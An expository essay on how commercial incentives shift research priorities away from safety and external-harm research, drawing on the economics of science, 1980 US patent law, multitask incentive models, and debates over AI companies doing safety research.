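# How research priorities drift toward commercial products, and what this means for safety research

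## What it means for research priorities to drift toward products

Many scientific fields begin with researchers who share their tools and findings freely, and later turn toward work that companies can sell. Sociologists and economists have long debated how this shift affects research, often focusing on biology and medicine. The debate now matters to AI safety researchers because much of their research takes place inside companies that sell AI models.

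The history of a hot-spring bacterium includes both kinds of work. In the lecture slides *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, Azoulay recounts that Thomas Brock discovered *Thermus aquaticus* in the geysers of Yellowstone National Park in 1967, and that the microbe went into the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies cultures to other laboratories. In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the company Cetus, conceived the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. Cetus patented the method, which came to rely on a heat-resistant enzyme from Brock's bacterium.

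The bacterium in the collection was an *open scientific tool*, meaning a method, material, dataset or program that other researchers may use, inspect and build on. The DNA-copying kits that companies later sold are *deployable products*, meaning results that someone develops for sale or for customers to use. The maker of a deployable product may keep its workings private.

*Research drift* is a lasting change in what a field or laboratory studies, caused by where the money is rather than by what researchers have learned. The story of Brock and Mullis doesn't yet include drift. It would if microbiologists had stopped collecting odd bacteria because the grants and jobs had moved to DNA copying. If they had stopped because they had already catalogued the springs, that would be ordinary progress, even though their publication lists might look much the same.

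*Appropriability* is the extent to which the funder of research can keep the gains from it. *Disclosure* means making results, methods, materials or code available to outsiders, even if only in part or after a delay.

### How open science rewards discovery

Knowledge is hard to sell. David (2003) explains in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, and that its owner has trouble keeping it from others. A sensible buyer wants to know what the idea is before paying, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer already has part of its value. Private firms therefore tend to spend too little on research whose gains they cannot keep, especially fundamental research, whose uses may turn up in fields the discoverer never considered. Governments can respond by funding research and letting everyone use the results, or by granting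 patents and copyrights so that inventors can charge for their work.

Open science depends mostly on public and charitable money, and on a code of conduct that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). The code has four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or standing of the person who makes it. "Communism", by which Merton meant common ownership, assigns findings to the whole community. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and logic. Merton attributed the fourth norm, disinterestedness, to peers checking scientists' work closely enough to make honest conduct in their own interest, not to unusual selflessness, as readers tend to assume.

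Common ownership is the norm that matters most for drift. Under it, discoverers keep little beyond recognition, such as having a law of nature named after them. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of this norm and cited Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish but thought him selfish. Merton also saw that the norm clashed with the treatment of technology as private property, and cited an 1897 American court ruling that allowed inventors to withhold their inventions from the public. Some scientists of his day took out patents to keep their work in public use.

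Merton's account leaves a gap, since it does not fully explain why ambitious people would go on giving their discoveries away. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, filled it with an argument about incentives. The heart of it is *priority*, the rule that credit goes to whoever publishes a finding first. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, restate the reasoning in steps:

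- A funder cannot see how hard a researcher is working. Pay for effort, and an idle researcher can claim to have tried and failed. The funder therefore has to pay for results.
- Only the first report of a result is worth much. A runner-up adds little that is new, and may simply have copied the winner, so nearly all the reward goes to whoever was first.
- Nobody can claim to be first without publishing. The act of giving a finding away thus creates the one kind of ownership that a scientist gets.
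- Races are risky, and most people cannot live on prizes. Universities therefore pay a fixed salary as well, usually for teaching.

The scheme does not produce complete openness, as its defenders know, because researchers hold back partial results for fear that a rival will use them to finish the work first. Credit is also divided less unevenly than the winner-take-all theory suggests, though teams still have good reason to avoid losing a race. Stein (2021) examined races in structural biology, where a shared databank of protein structures makes it possible to identify teams that were working on the same problem. The losing teams were 18 percent less likely to reach a top-ten journal and received 20 percent fewer citations, but they were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish at all.

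Research for private profit is rewarded differently. Owners can earn money from knowledge while others lack it, and each outsider who learns it may become a competitor, so secrecy is the natural policy. A patent falls between secrecy and open disclosure, because the inventor has to describe the invention publicly and in return gets exclusive rights to its use for a time. Dasgupta and his co-authors call the system that rewards disclosure "Science" and the one that rewards exclusive control "Technology". This distinction is separate from the one between basic and applied research, since the same chemist could run the same experiment under either system and only who learns the results would differ. Firms that hire scientists combine the two systems, and *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models the resulting friction between employees who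 want to publish and employers whose competitive position may suffer if they do.

None of these economists wanted to abolish commercial research. Barba Navaretti and colleagues argue that a society does better with both systems, partly because teams competing under a single set of rewards choose projects that are too similar. They worried about the balance between the two, and already in 1996 they saw "disquieting signs" that governments had begun to think of all knowledge as productive capital, as firms do.

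### Two legal changes in 1980

By then, American law had made university research, and biology in particular, much easier to own. The Bayh-Dole Act of December 1980 covered inventions from federally funded research. *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends* (Liotta, 2026) reports that before the Act, the government owned the patents on these inventions and licensed fewer than 5 percent of them to companies. Liotta, a chemist who patented HIV drugs from a university laboratory, writes as an advocate of the law.

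Under the Act, a university or small firm may "elect to retain title" to what it invents with federal money. According to the text in govinfo's *Title 35—Patents*, it must report the invention to the funding agency, decide within two years of that report whether it wants ownership, and file for a patent if it does. The government keeps a free licence for its own use, along with march-in rights, which let it make the owner license the invention to somebody else in certain circumstances. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether a high price should count as such a circumstance. The Act's aims have included commercialisation from the start, but Congress added the words about not "unduly encumbering future research and discovery" only in 2000.

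The Act's terms are being disputed again. The US Commerce Secretary has proposed that the government take up to half of the royalties from such patents, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ep. 218* (2026) suggests that the whole arrangement may be under threat.

In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, also decided in 1980, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a living organism made by an inventor could be patented. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist whose application belonged to General Electric, had put several plasmids (small loops of DNA separate from the chromosome) into a single bacterium so that it could break down several components of crude oil. The patent examiner accepted his claims to the method but refused his claims to the bacterium itself. The majority distinguished products of nature from things people make, and gave no weight to whether the thing was alive. Laws of nature and newly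 found wild plants still cannot be patented. The four dissenters argued that Congress had passed special statutes for plants in 1930 and 1970 and had expressly excluded bacteria from the later one, which made little sense if bacteria were already patentable.

### Four channels from the market to the laboratory

Commerce can move a field's priorities through money, people, property rights, and the standards by which researchers judge work.

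Funding is the obvious cause of drift, since whoever pays gets to choose among proposals. The federal government is still the main funder of research at American universities, covering 55 percent of their research spending in fiscal 2024, or $64.7 billion out of $117.7 billion, according to Chan and Tierney (2026) in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*. A field that gets most of its budget from companies is more exposed to commercial pressure. The source of income may also affect how openly researchers share their work. Barba Navaretti and colleagues suggest that medieval Indian logicians guarded their methods, some of which died with them, because they lived off patrons and pupils, while the Church supported European monks who copied and checked texts openly. The mechanism is plausible enough, though they make this sweeping historical claim only in an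 aside.

Money can also change a field without changing anybody's opinions. *Industrial selection* is the name for a change that comes about because some researchers get funding and others do not, though no researcher has a change of mind. The same 1996 paper contains a good analogy. Chinese inventions reached medieval Europe in a steady stream along the Silk Road, while Chinese science had almost no influence there. Merchants carried what had an immediate practical use. They needed no view on Chinese astronomy to leave it behind. (Selection by merchants was only part of the reason, as Europeans who believed the sun to be perfect could have done little with Chinese records of sunspots.)

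Researchers also move to companies, which recruit from the same pool as universities. A researcher who leaves a university for a company takes know-how that isn't recorded in papers, and students lose that researcher's attention. Dasgupta and David's *Toward a new economics of science*, as summarized on AcaWiki, warns that even small changes, such as training fewer doctoral students or pushing the transfer of university work to industry, could do unintended damage.

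Property rights affect which research questions a laboratory can expect to make money from. If the law allows a patent on a modified bacterium but not on a fact about how bacteria spread, a laboratory that wants royalties has a reason to modify bacteria rather than study how they spread. Patents also raise costs for everyone who needs a patented tool, and David thinks high access charges are especially harmful to exploratory work.

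Standards are the hardest of the four to observe. An academic's peers decide whether a result is significant, and David points out that this steers researchers toward problems whose solution will help other researchers. Customers judge a product by whether it works for them. If referees and hiring committees gradually come to judge research the same way, a field can change direction even while its budget, staff and patent rules stay the same.

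### Safety research and the question of who is harmed

A *safety-oriented agenda* is a research programme that aims to find, measure or prevent harm from a technology. Companies have good reason to fund some of these programmes, because some harms fall on their customers. A shipping firm buying an oil-eating microbe, for example, would pay to learn whether it sickens the crew or ruins the tanks. The firm would have much less reason to pay for a study of whether the microbe, once loose, spoils a fishery two hundred miles away. Damage to the fishery would be an *external harm*, one that falls on people other than the product's maker and buyer. Similarly, a business will pay extra for an AI coding assistant that does not delete the company's files, but rather less for one that refuses to help strangers break into somebody else's network.

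Companies therefore have trouble profiting from research on external harm for two reasons. Rivals can use the findings for free, as with any published research, and the people the findings protect are not customers. A study may even reduce its sponsor's sales. However, legal liability can turn external harm into a company's own expense, so once the fishermen can sue, the shipping firm has a strong reason to want the study.

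The patent office can grant a patent for something new and useful without asking whether it might harm others. Opponents of Chakrabarty's patent gave the Supreme Court warnings, some from Nobel laureates, that genetic research could spread pollution and disease. The majority answered that Congress was competent to weigh such dangers and judges were not. It also noted that the National Institutes of Health had issued safety guidelines in 1976 for the genetic research it sponsored, and had relaxed them two years later.

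### Why drift is hard to measure

Counting papers can be a badly misleading way to detect drift. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 200 of them on safety. Some years later, after companies have arrived, it publishes 3,000 a year, 300 of them on safety. Safety's share has halved, from 20 percent to 10 percent, even though the number of safety papers has grown by half.

Whether the number of safety papers or their share of all papers matters more depends on how the hazards arise. If the dangers form a fairly fixed list of problems, researchers will get through it faster with 300 safety papers a year than with 200, and the falling share is no great loss. If every new technique brings its own dangers, the ratio of safety papers to others matters more, and it has worsened from one for every four to one for every nine. Companies may also do safety research and keep it private, in which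 case a drop in published work would partly reflect secrecy and be weak evidence of a drop in effort.

Even a perfect count would not measure drift, because drift is defined by comparison with what the field would have studied without commercial influence, which nobody observes. Suppose that without companies the invented field would have grown to only 1,200 papers, with safety still at 20 percent. It would then have produced 240 safety papers, so commerce has added 60. Suppose instead that governments, seeing no private money, would have built a public programme that produced 400 safety papers a year. Commerce has then reduced the number of safety papers by 100. The published record is identical in both cases. Someone who holds the *displacement view*, that commercial incentives crowd out research without a market, will find the second case more plausible. Someone who holds the *support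 view*, that commercial work funds, informs and speeds research, including safety research, will find the first more plausible.

Researchers try to estimate the missing comparison indirectly, for instance by following university scientists before and after they patent, or by looking for an abrupt shift in research when the law changes. The year 1980 is poorly suited to the second method because both legal changes came within months of each other, just as new methods of splicing DNA were opening up questions that biologists would have wanted to pursue anyway.

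The *Chakrabarty* majority guessed that genetic research would continue with or without patents. Scientists had already done a great deal of it before anyone could be sure of a patent, so the justices reasoned that patents might speed it up or slow it down, "but that is all". This seems sound, but priorities can still drift if patents speed up some lines of work more than others. If the hope of a patent doubles the pace of work on saleable microbes but doesn't change the pace of research on how they spread, the field's priorities have shifted even though no research has stopped.

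## The case that commercial incentives crowd out research nobody can sell

Supporters of the displacement view think such a difference in pace, if it lasts, changes what a field studies. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University, came to the view through a hazard study. In 1979 he and his students investigated whether the chemical company W.R. Grace had polluted wells in Acton, Massachusetts. He recalls in Tufts Journal's *Science for sale* that a Grace vice president visited the university's president before the report came out and tried to stop its release. The president refused. Grace had no foothold at Tufts, and Krimsky wondered how the meeting would have gone if it had.

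Sheldon Krimsky's *Science in the Private Interest* (2003) is about universities where companies have a foothold. American Scientist (2004) quotes his warning that universities turned into "private enterprise zones" stop being "independent and disinterested centers of learning". By his count, American universities received 96 patents in 1965 and 3,200 in 2000. Besides fraud, he fears that society will run short of experts who have no stake in the companies they might need to investigate. Asking scientists to declare their financial ties would reveal that shortage but not fix it.

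Mirowski, an economist and historian of science at the University of Notre Dame, blames ideas as well as money in *Science-Mart* (2011). He argues that neoliberal thinkers persuaded governments to stop treating science as a public good, and that the Bayh-Dole Act was one of many reforms to that end, but not the main one. According to a review in *Society and Space*, he also claims that biotechnology firms pick problems with solutions they can easily find and sell, and leave conditions such as dementia to others. Dementia is an odd example, since a drug that worked would have millions of buyers. Firms that avoid it are put off by the difficulty of developing a drug, not by the lack of a market.

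The same reviewer objects that Mirowski's history relies heavily on bioscience and fits climate science badly. Krimsky, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2011), shared many of its worries but thought the health of science was hard to measure. He also pointed out that many universities still grant tenure mainly for good scholarship rather than commercial income. Economists and philosophers of science make the more exact arguments for displacement.

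### Why knowledge of harm is an extreme case

The economic argument goes back to Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on basic research and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow argued that a buyer cannot judge an idea before hearing it and need not pay for it afterwards. Besides having difficulty keeping the gains from research, firms face a risk of failure that they cannot fully insure against, because insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. Arrow also pointed out that any price above the cost of sharing a discovery discourages some potential users.

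Commercial incentives are weakest for basic research, because its main use is in further research. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. A patent holder might be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But a second inventor who reads the result and starts testing related metals has also used the discovery, and a patent law that required payment for this would be impossibly complicated. He concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, would need to fund such work.

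In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but admitted one mistake. He had assumed that nobody could patent descriptions of natural phenomena, and by 2006 there were patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. Whether research can be sold therefore depends partly on the law. Knowledge of external harm is harder to sell this way. The owner of a gene patent can charge people who want to use the gene, but nobody would pay to license the finding that an activity damages a fishery.

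Some invented figures show how much this case differs from Arrow's. Suppose two studies each cost a firm $1 million and are each worth $50 million to the world. The first finds a cheaper way to grow the oil-eating microbe. The firm keeps a tenth of the gain, or $5 million, so it runs the study. The second finds that the microbe ruins fisheries. Fishermen get the whole $50 million, and the firm loses $8 million in sales. If a government refunds the cost of the second study, the firm is $8 million worse off. If the firm thinks beforehand that harmful and harmless results are equally likely, it expects to lose $4 million by running the study, even with the refund.

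In Arrow's model, a firm does too little research because it keeps too small a share of the benefit. But when a firm would pay to avoid a result, a subsidy that only covers the cost of the research will not persuade it to do the work.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies the same problem within a single job. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no standard test measures well.

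The reasoning carries over to a researcher who spends *p* hours a week on a product and *h* hours on a study of its hazards. Her employer can measure her product work, at least roughly. It cannot easily measure the hazard study, because a report of no danger may come from careful work or from hardly any. It therefore pays her a fixed wage *W* plus a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of product output. Leaving aside her dislike of an uncertain income, which does not affect how she divides her time, her expected payoff is

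*W* + *bp* − *C*(*p* + *h*),

where *C* is what the effort costs her personally. That cost depends only on her total hours. If she moves one hour from the hazard study to the product, *C* stays the same and her pay rises by *b*. The same is true of the next hour, and of every hour after that until *h* reaches zero. Any bonus at all, however small, is enough.

Without a bonus, she has no reason to move hours between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a researcher who likes a 40-hour week will work it for a fixed wage and divide her time as her employer asks, say 25 hours on the product and 15 on hazards. With the bonus, she spends all 40 hours on the product, and perhaps a few more. Measured output goes up, and the employer may well think the scheme is a success.

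They therefore concluded that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer could measure the other task and the worker responds strongly to money. This surprised economists who thought of pay mainly as a way to motivate effort.

They also treat the milder case in which the two tasks compete only partly for the worker's effort. When the employer can measure product work without error, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

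*b* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour of product work, *B*₂ is the value of one more hour of hazard work, and *k* is the amount of hazard work lost for each extra hour of product work. If *B*₁ is $200, *B*₂ is $300, and *k* is one half, the best bonus is $50.

The formula includes only the *employer's* gains. If all the harm falls on outsiders, the hazard hour may be worth $300 to them and nothing to the company, which then sets the bonus at $200. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer limits bonuses because it wants both tasks done. A company that does not bear the harm has no such reason, and the people harmed are not party to the contract.

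Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job. One worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong incentives, and another takes the rest for pay that depends less on results. A company could put hazard research in a separate team on fixed salaries. This protects the team members' research time, but a manager still decides how large the team should be. If that manager's bonus depends on sales, the manager has the same incentive to neglect hazard research. It is also easier to close a separate team than to remove one duty from everybody's job.

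### How a field can change while its researchers do not

The multitask model assumes that researchers respond to pay, but industrial selection can shift a field even if they don't. Imagine a field with 50 laboratories working on a question with commercial value and 50 studying a hazard. Companies fund the first group, which grows by 20 percent each round, while the second stays the same size. After five rounds the first group has about 124 laboratories and makes up 71 percent of the field. After ten it has about 310, or 86 percent. Nobody has switched questions or changed an opinion, and every laboratory may have done excellent work throughout.

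*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a real case from heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats often come before heart attacks, so many cardiologists in the late 1970s hoped that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was wary and tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle instead counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

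Drug companies funded the second approach. They had Morganroth chair a conference they arranged on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he took their money. His method gradually became the default, even among researchers with no industry funding. Then in 1989 a large randomised trial, in which many industry-funded researchers played leading roles, showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed at least tens of thousands of people. Those people were the drugs' own users, whom a company has more reason to protect than it does outsiders.

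To rule out hidden individual bias as the cause, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money doesn't affect any researcher's judgement. Twenty researchers compare two treatments, which succeed 50 percent and 45 percent of the time. They share data and update their beliefs rationally, but they measure success in different ways, and some of their methods favour the worse treatment. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, usually a productive one. A company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favours its drug enough.

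Even modest company funding made the group much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made things worse. When everyone began with the same method, the company had nothing to select between, so its money had no effect. Adding a public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants. If it backed the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those the company had already made productive.

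Holman and Bruner's simulation is about rival methods, and the displacement view extends it to rival questions. This is reasonable, since a company can favour a question as easily as a method, but it depends on what the two groups of researchers compete for. In the invented field above, the hazard laboratories lose share but still number 50 at the end. The simulated community always has 20 members, so one method can spread only by displacing another. If university posts and doctoral students are similarly limited, selection reduces the amount of hazard research as well as its share. If there were 100 posts and the saleable question took 86 percent of them, 14 would be left for the hazard.

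### How technology companies can shape the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to social media, search engines and AI. It describes several kinds of influence, few of which require anyone to break a rule.

A company can suppress its own research findings. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

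A company can also publish its research selectively. Facebook employees reported a substantial fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts at once, but hate speech was rising and then falling on every platform at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they suspect there were some. Outsiders can't check, because there is nothing like medicine's public registries of clinical trials.

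Design choices matter even when a company publishes a study in full. Twitter tested whether users' fact-checking notes slowed the spread of misinformation, and found that people engaged less with a post once it had a note. Most of the sharing had happened before the notes appeared, so the notes would have looked far less effective if Twitter had measured total sharing.

Companies choose whom to fund, too. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content. The research may be sound and useful, but it treats the problem as one of user behaviour and draws attention away from how the platforms are built.

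Finally, companies control what data academics can study. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. After they had produced several papers, the dataset turned out to lack nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that the error was deliberate. Facebook said it restricted academics' access to protect privacy, though it gave private companies less restricted data for free.

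Some of these examples support the displacement view better than others. Buried and selectively published studies are failures of disclosure, since the research was still done. Selective funding and restricted data are closer to drift, because they affect which questions outsiders can study at all. The alleged legal advice at Meta is the clearest case of displacement, since it would have stopped hazard research before it began. No one knows how common any of this is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the leaks as a sign that much more research has been suppressed, which is plausible, but leaks are a poor basis for estimating how much.

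Proponents of this view also point to a gap in resources. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while federal grants for the study of misinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. One percent of Meta's spending that year exceeds the federal total. The comparison can also support the opposing view, since a company that put that one percent into research on hazards could outspend the government.

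### What the view predicts and where its models could fail

If commerce displaces research in these ways, we should expect scientists who begin to patent to turn toward saleable questions and do less of their other work. We should also expect research on external harm to decline more than research on harm to customers, and a field's questions to shift toward what companies fund, even when individual studies are honest. The view would be hard to defend if research on external harm usually kept pace with product research as companies moved in, without public money or legal pressure to sustain it.

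The models leave out much that might prevent such results. Many researchers value work on hazards for its own sake, and Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this kind of motive when they assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without a bonus. If the researcher in the earlier example values an hour of hazard work at $60, a $50 bonus for product work will not make her switch, but a $200 bonus will. Arrow also stressed motives other than money in explaining why basic research happens at all. Industrial selection is harder to answer this way, because a researcher devoted to a question still needs money for a laboratory.

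Reputation may also help. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to expose a hazard can build a career on it, and a company that finds and fixes its own faults may win trust. But scientists and companies gain reputation from research the public can see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare some collaborations between companies and academics to greenwashing, in which a firm advertises small environmental gestures to improve its image.

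Legal liability does the most to remove the problem, but its effect on research depends on the rule. A company that must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it knew of the danger gains by looking early, while one that pays only if it knew can save money by not looking. The advice Meta's lawyers allegedly gave to avoid trouble with regulators follows the same logic.

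## The case that commercial work supports research, including safety research

Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, gave an early version of the displacement view in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*. He argued for government funding of science in peacetime and warned that applied research drives out pure research when people mix the two. Those who think commercial work supports research reply that a practical aim often leads researchers to basic discoveries.

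### Research that seeks both understanding and use

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes rejected Bush's sharp division between basic and applied science. In the talk *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes points out that Louis Pasteur would have to stand at both ends of the line people often draw from basic to applied research. Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, and he also wanted to stop milk and wine from spoiling and to fight disease in silkworms, sheep, chickens and people.

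Stokes asks separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a practical use in mind. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom only to understand it, while Thomas Edison wanted only a working electric light. Pasteur sought both understanding and practical use, and Stokes calls such work "use-inspired basic research".

A field can therefore turn toward practical problems without giving up basic science, but it may also neglect basic science, as Edison did. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd electrical effect, wrote it down and went back to his lamps. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had pursued the effect. The diagram shows that researchers can combine practical and basic work, as Pasteur did, but not how often commerce leads them to do so rather than to work as Edison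 did.

### Tools and questions from industry

Industry can give scientists things to study that did not exist before. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, became fascinated by the surfaces of the company's electronic components, which nobody had seen until manufacturers made them. He won a Nobel Prize for explaining their behaviour, and his work led to patents that protected the company's market for years.

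The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who collected many such cases, said in a talk recorded in CSPO's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1995) that the invention of the transistor set off an enormous amount of fundamental research on crystals and surfaces. *The relationship between science and technology* (Brooks, 1994) gives figures for how much this changed physics. In a 1964 survey of about 1,900 scientists with doctorates who worked on solid-state physics and electronics in industry, only 2.5 percent had trained in solid-state physics. By the early 1970s, about 40 percent of all physics doctorates were in that field and its close relatives. This large new branch of physics probably grew in part through research drift, since the electronics industry had jobs to offer, and it also grew in response to new discoveries.

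Companies also supply open scientific tools. *Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge* (Mody, 2009) tells the history of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show single atoms. In 1978 IBM asked Gerd Binnig and Heini Rohrer to find ways of examining thin films for a supercomputer. IBM had cancelled the supercomputer by the time they devised the microscope. They hid their work from managers for a while, and encouraged university colleagues to build copies so that they could point to outside interest. They won the Nobel Prize in 1986. Digital Instruments, a company started by a physics professor, then sold more than 300 microscopes in about three years, to many scientists who could not have built their own.

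Mody concludes that links between companies and universities are "desirable, even necessary", but he opposes running universities as businesses. The microscope spread because its inventors could turn to universities when their company had no use for it. This is good evidence that industry can help science, but weaker evidence that managers will choose to do so.

Rosenberg also acknowledged that commercial support for research has limits. He said profit-making firms do scientific research only when they cannot get the knowledge more cheaply. His *Uncertainty and Technological Change* cites surveys in which about 80 percent of research and development spending went on improving existing products. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones. According to AcaWiki's summary of his 1990 paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with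 their own money)?*, the firms best placed to benefit from basic research are those that can plan far ahead. By 1995 he thought industrial research was becoming short-sighted, as companies closed central laboratories and moved the work closer to their products, though he added that the closures might well make commercial sense.

### When a research line should move to a firm

Universities and firms may also be suited to different stages of the same work. In the model in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008), they differ in who chooses the work. A university lets scientists decide, while a firm directs them and has to pay them more to accept this. A firm can buy exclusive rights to an idea at any stage, so the model doesn't depend on the usual argument for public science, that firms cannot keep the gains.

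A product earns money only if every stage of its development succeeds. At each stage, scientists can follow a practical route that may lead to the next stage, or another route that will not. Nobody knows beforehand which they will prefer. Suppose, using invented figures, that they prefer the practical route 80 percent of the time and that it works half the time. Suppose also that a university scientist costs $100,000, while a firm's scientist costs $200,000 because of the one-in-five chance of having to do unwelcome work.

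- **Near the end,** success at the current stage is worth $10 million. The firm makes its scientist take the practical route, so it has a 50 percent chance of success and an expected gain of $4.8 million after salary. The university has a 40 percent chance and an expected gain of $3.9 million.
- **Near the beginning,** success is worth only $300,000, because so many later stages could still fail. The firm expects to receive $150,000 and pay $200,000, so it loses $50,000. The university expects $120,000 and pays $100,000, so it gains $20,000.

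The firm does better whenever

*pV* > *z*,

where *p* is the chance that the practical route works, *V* is the value of success at that stage, and *z* is the extra pay a scientist would want for work that he or she was certain to dislike. In the example, *z* is $500,000, so the firm does better once *V* exceeds $1 million. Since *V* rises as a project gets closer to completion, the work should move from university to firm once and never move back.

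The values can differ enormously between stages. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten stages. If the last nine stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, completing the first is worth only about $10 million.

The pay gap in the model is real, though smaller than in this example. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that firms had to pay roughly 20 to 30 percent more when they offered less scientific freedom. The gap may understate the value of that freedom, because the comparison leaves out scientists who would not work for a firm at any wage.

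Suppose a university sells each idea as soon as any firm will pay something for it. In the simplest version of the model, with one scientist at each stage, an early sale makes a project more likely to succeed once it is under way, because the firm keeps its scientist on the practical route. But the firm spends too much on wages, and a public funder who foresees this may never start the project.

An early sale can also lower the chance of success when the number of scientists varies. Aghion and colleagues give an example with eight stages and a finished product worth 100 units. The best plan keeps the first three stages in a university, which gives a 7.8 percent chance of success and an expected gain of 2.08. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4 percent and the gain to 0.06. The firm would hire only about two scientists for the second stage, giving that stage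 a 20 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent at a university. The example favors the university because it assumes that academic scientists cost nothing.

Selling an idea to a firm early has another drawback if longer projects sometimes open new fields. A firm that owns an idea might have one project two stages from sale and another five stages away. The longer project could be more valuable at university wages but lose money at the firm's wages, so the firm would put everyone on the shorter one. University scientists would probably make some progress on both. The more likely the longer project is to open new fields, and the more those fields are worth, the later the university should sell.

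The model therefore supports both views. In it, commercial work helps when a firm takes over a nearly finished project, but displaces other research when the firm takes over too soon. Some firms, such as 3M and Google, have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. Aghion and colleagues expect firms to allow less freedom as a project nears completion, because managers then have more to gain from directing the work.

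Timing is only part of the problem for safety research, because the model also equates a product's value to society with the money it earns. A firm about to release a product has a strong reason to direct scientists toward faults that would drive away customers. But when the harm falls on outsiders, as with the ruined fishery, the firm's power to direct scientists makes that harm less likely to be studied.

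### Why safety research may need a commercial developer

Unsafe products can cost their makers money. Buyers may leave, insurers may raise premiums or refuse cover, and courts may award damages. A company whose AI coding assistant deletes files by mistake has a good reason to find out why, and will probably hear about the fault from customers before university researchers do.

Brooks adds that foreseeing a technology's side effects often takes deeper science than inventing it. A chemical company may have to study the groundwater under its factory before it can dispose of waste safely. He thought such "defensive research" had steadily grown relative to research aimed at new products, but he gives no figures, and public funders may have paid for much of this research.

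Supporters also argue that only those who build advanced AI systems can study them properly. Some faults may appear only in the most capable models, and outsiders may not be able to inspect a model's internal workings or training data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes plans to prevent theft of the company's models and dangerous use of its products. Much of that work would be hard to do without the models and products.

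Outsiders can study a model if its developer releases it or grants them enough access, so the need for access is as much a reason to open existing models to researchers as to build more models. But a company can end the access it grants, and outsiders may have little control over when they get it, as academics found when they waited almost two years for Facebook's data.

A stronger argument is that sales can pay for research on large models, which requires expensive computing and staff who could earn high salaries elsewhere.

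Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, has defended its existence with a similar argument. Its *Core views on AI safety* calls safety research urgently important and asks for support from many public and private organisations. The company has since described its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. Anthropic repeated this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026.

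Whether a safety-focused company's commercial work helps safety depends largely on how much it speeds up rivals. Suppose the company adds 100 safety researchers to the field but also pushes its rivals to release new models a year sooner. The researchers then have a year less to finish their work, and the company may have done more harm than good. If its rivals would have moved just as fast without it, the 100 researchers are a clear gain. Supporting the case for commercial work therefore requires evidence about the company's effect on its rivals, not just a count of its safety papers.

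### Harm that customers do not notice

When the "calculated bet" passage circulated online in December 2025, the forum commenter kouteiheika asked sarcastically what could be safer than helping the US Department of Defense and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to kill people. The people harmed by military work are not the customers, and market pressure does little to prevent harm to non-customers or harm that appears only years after a sale.

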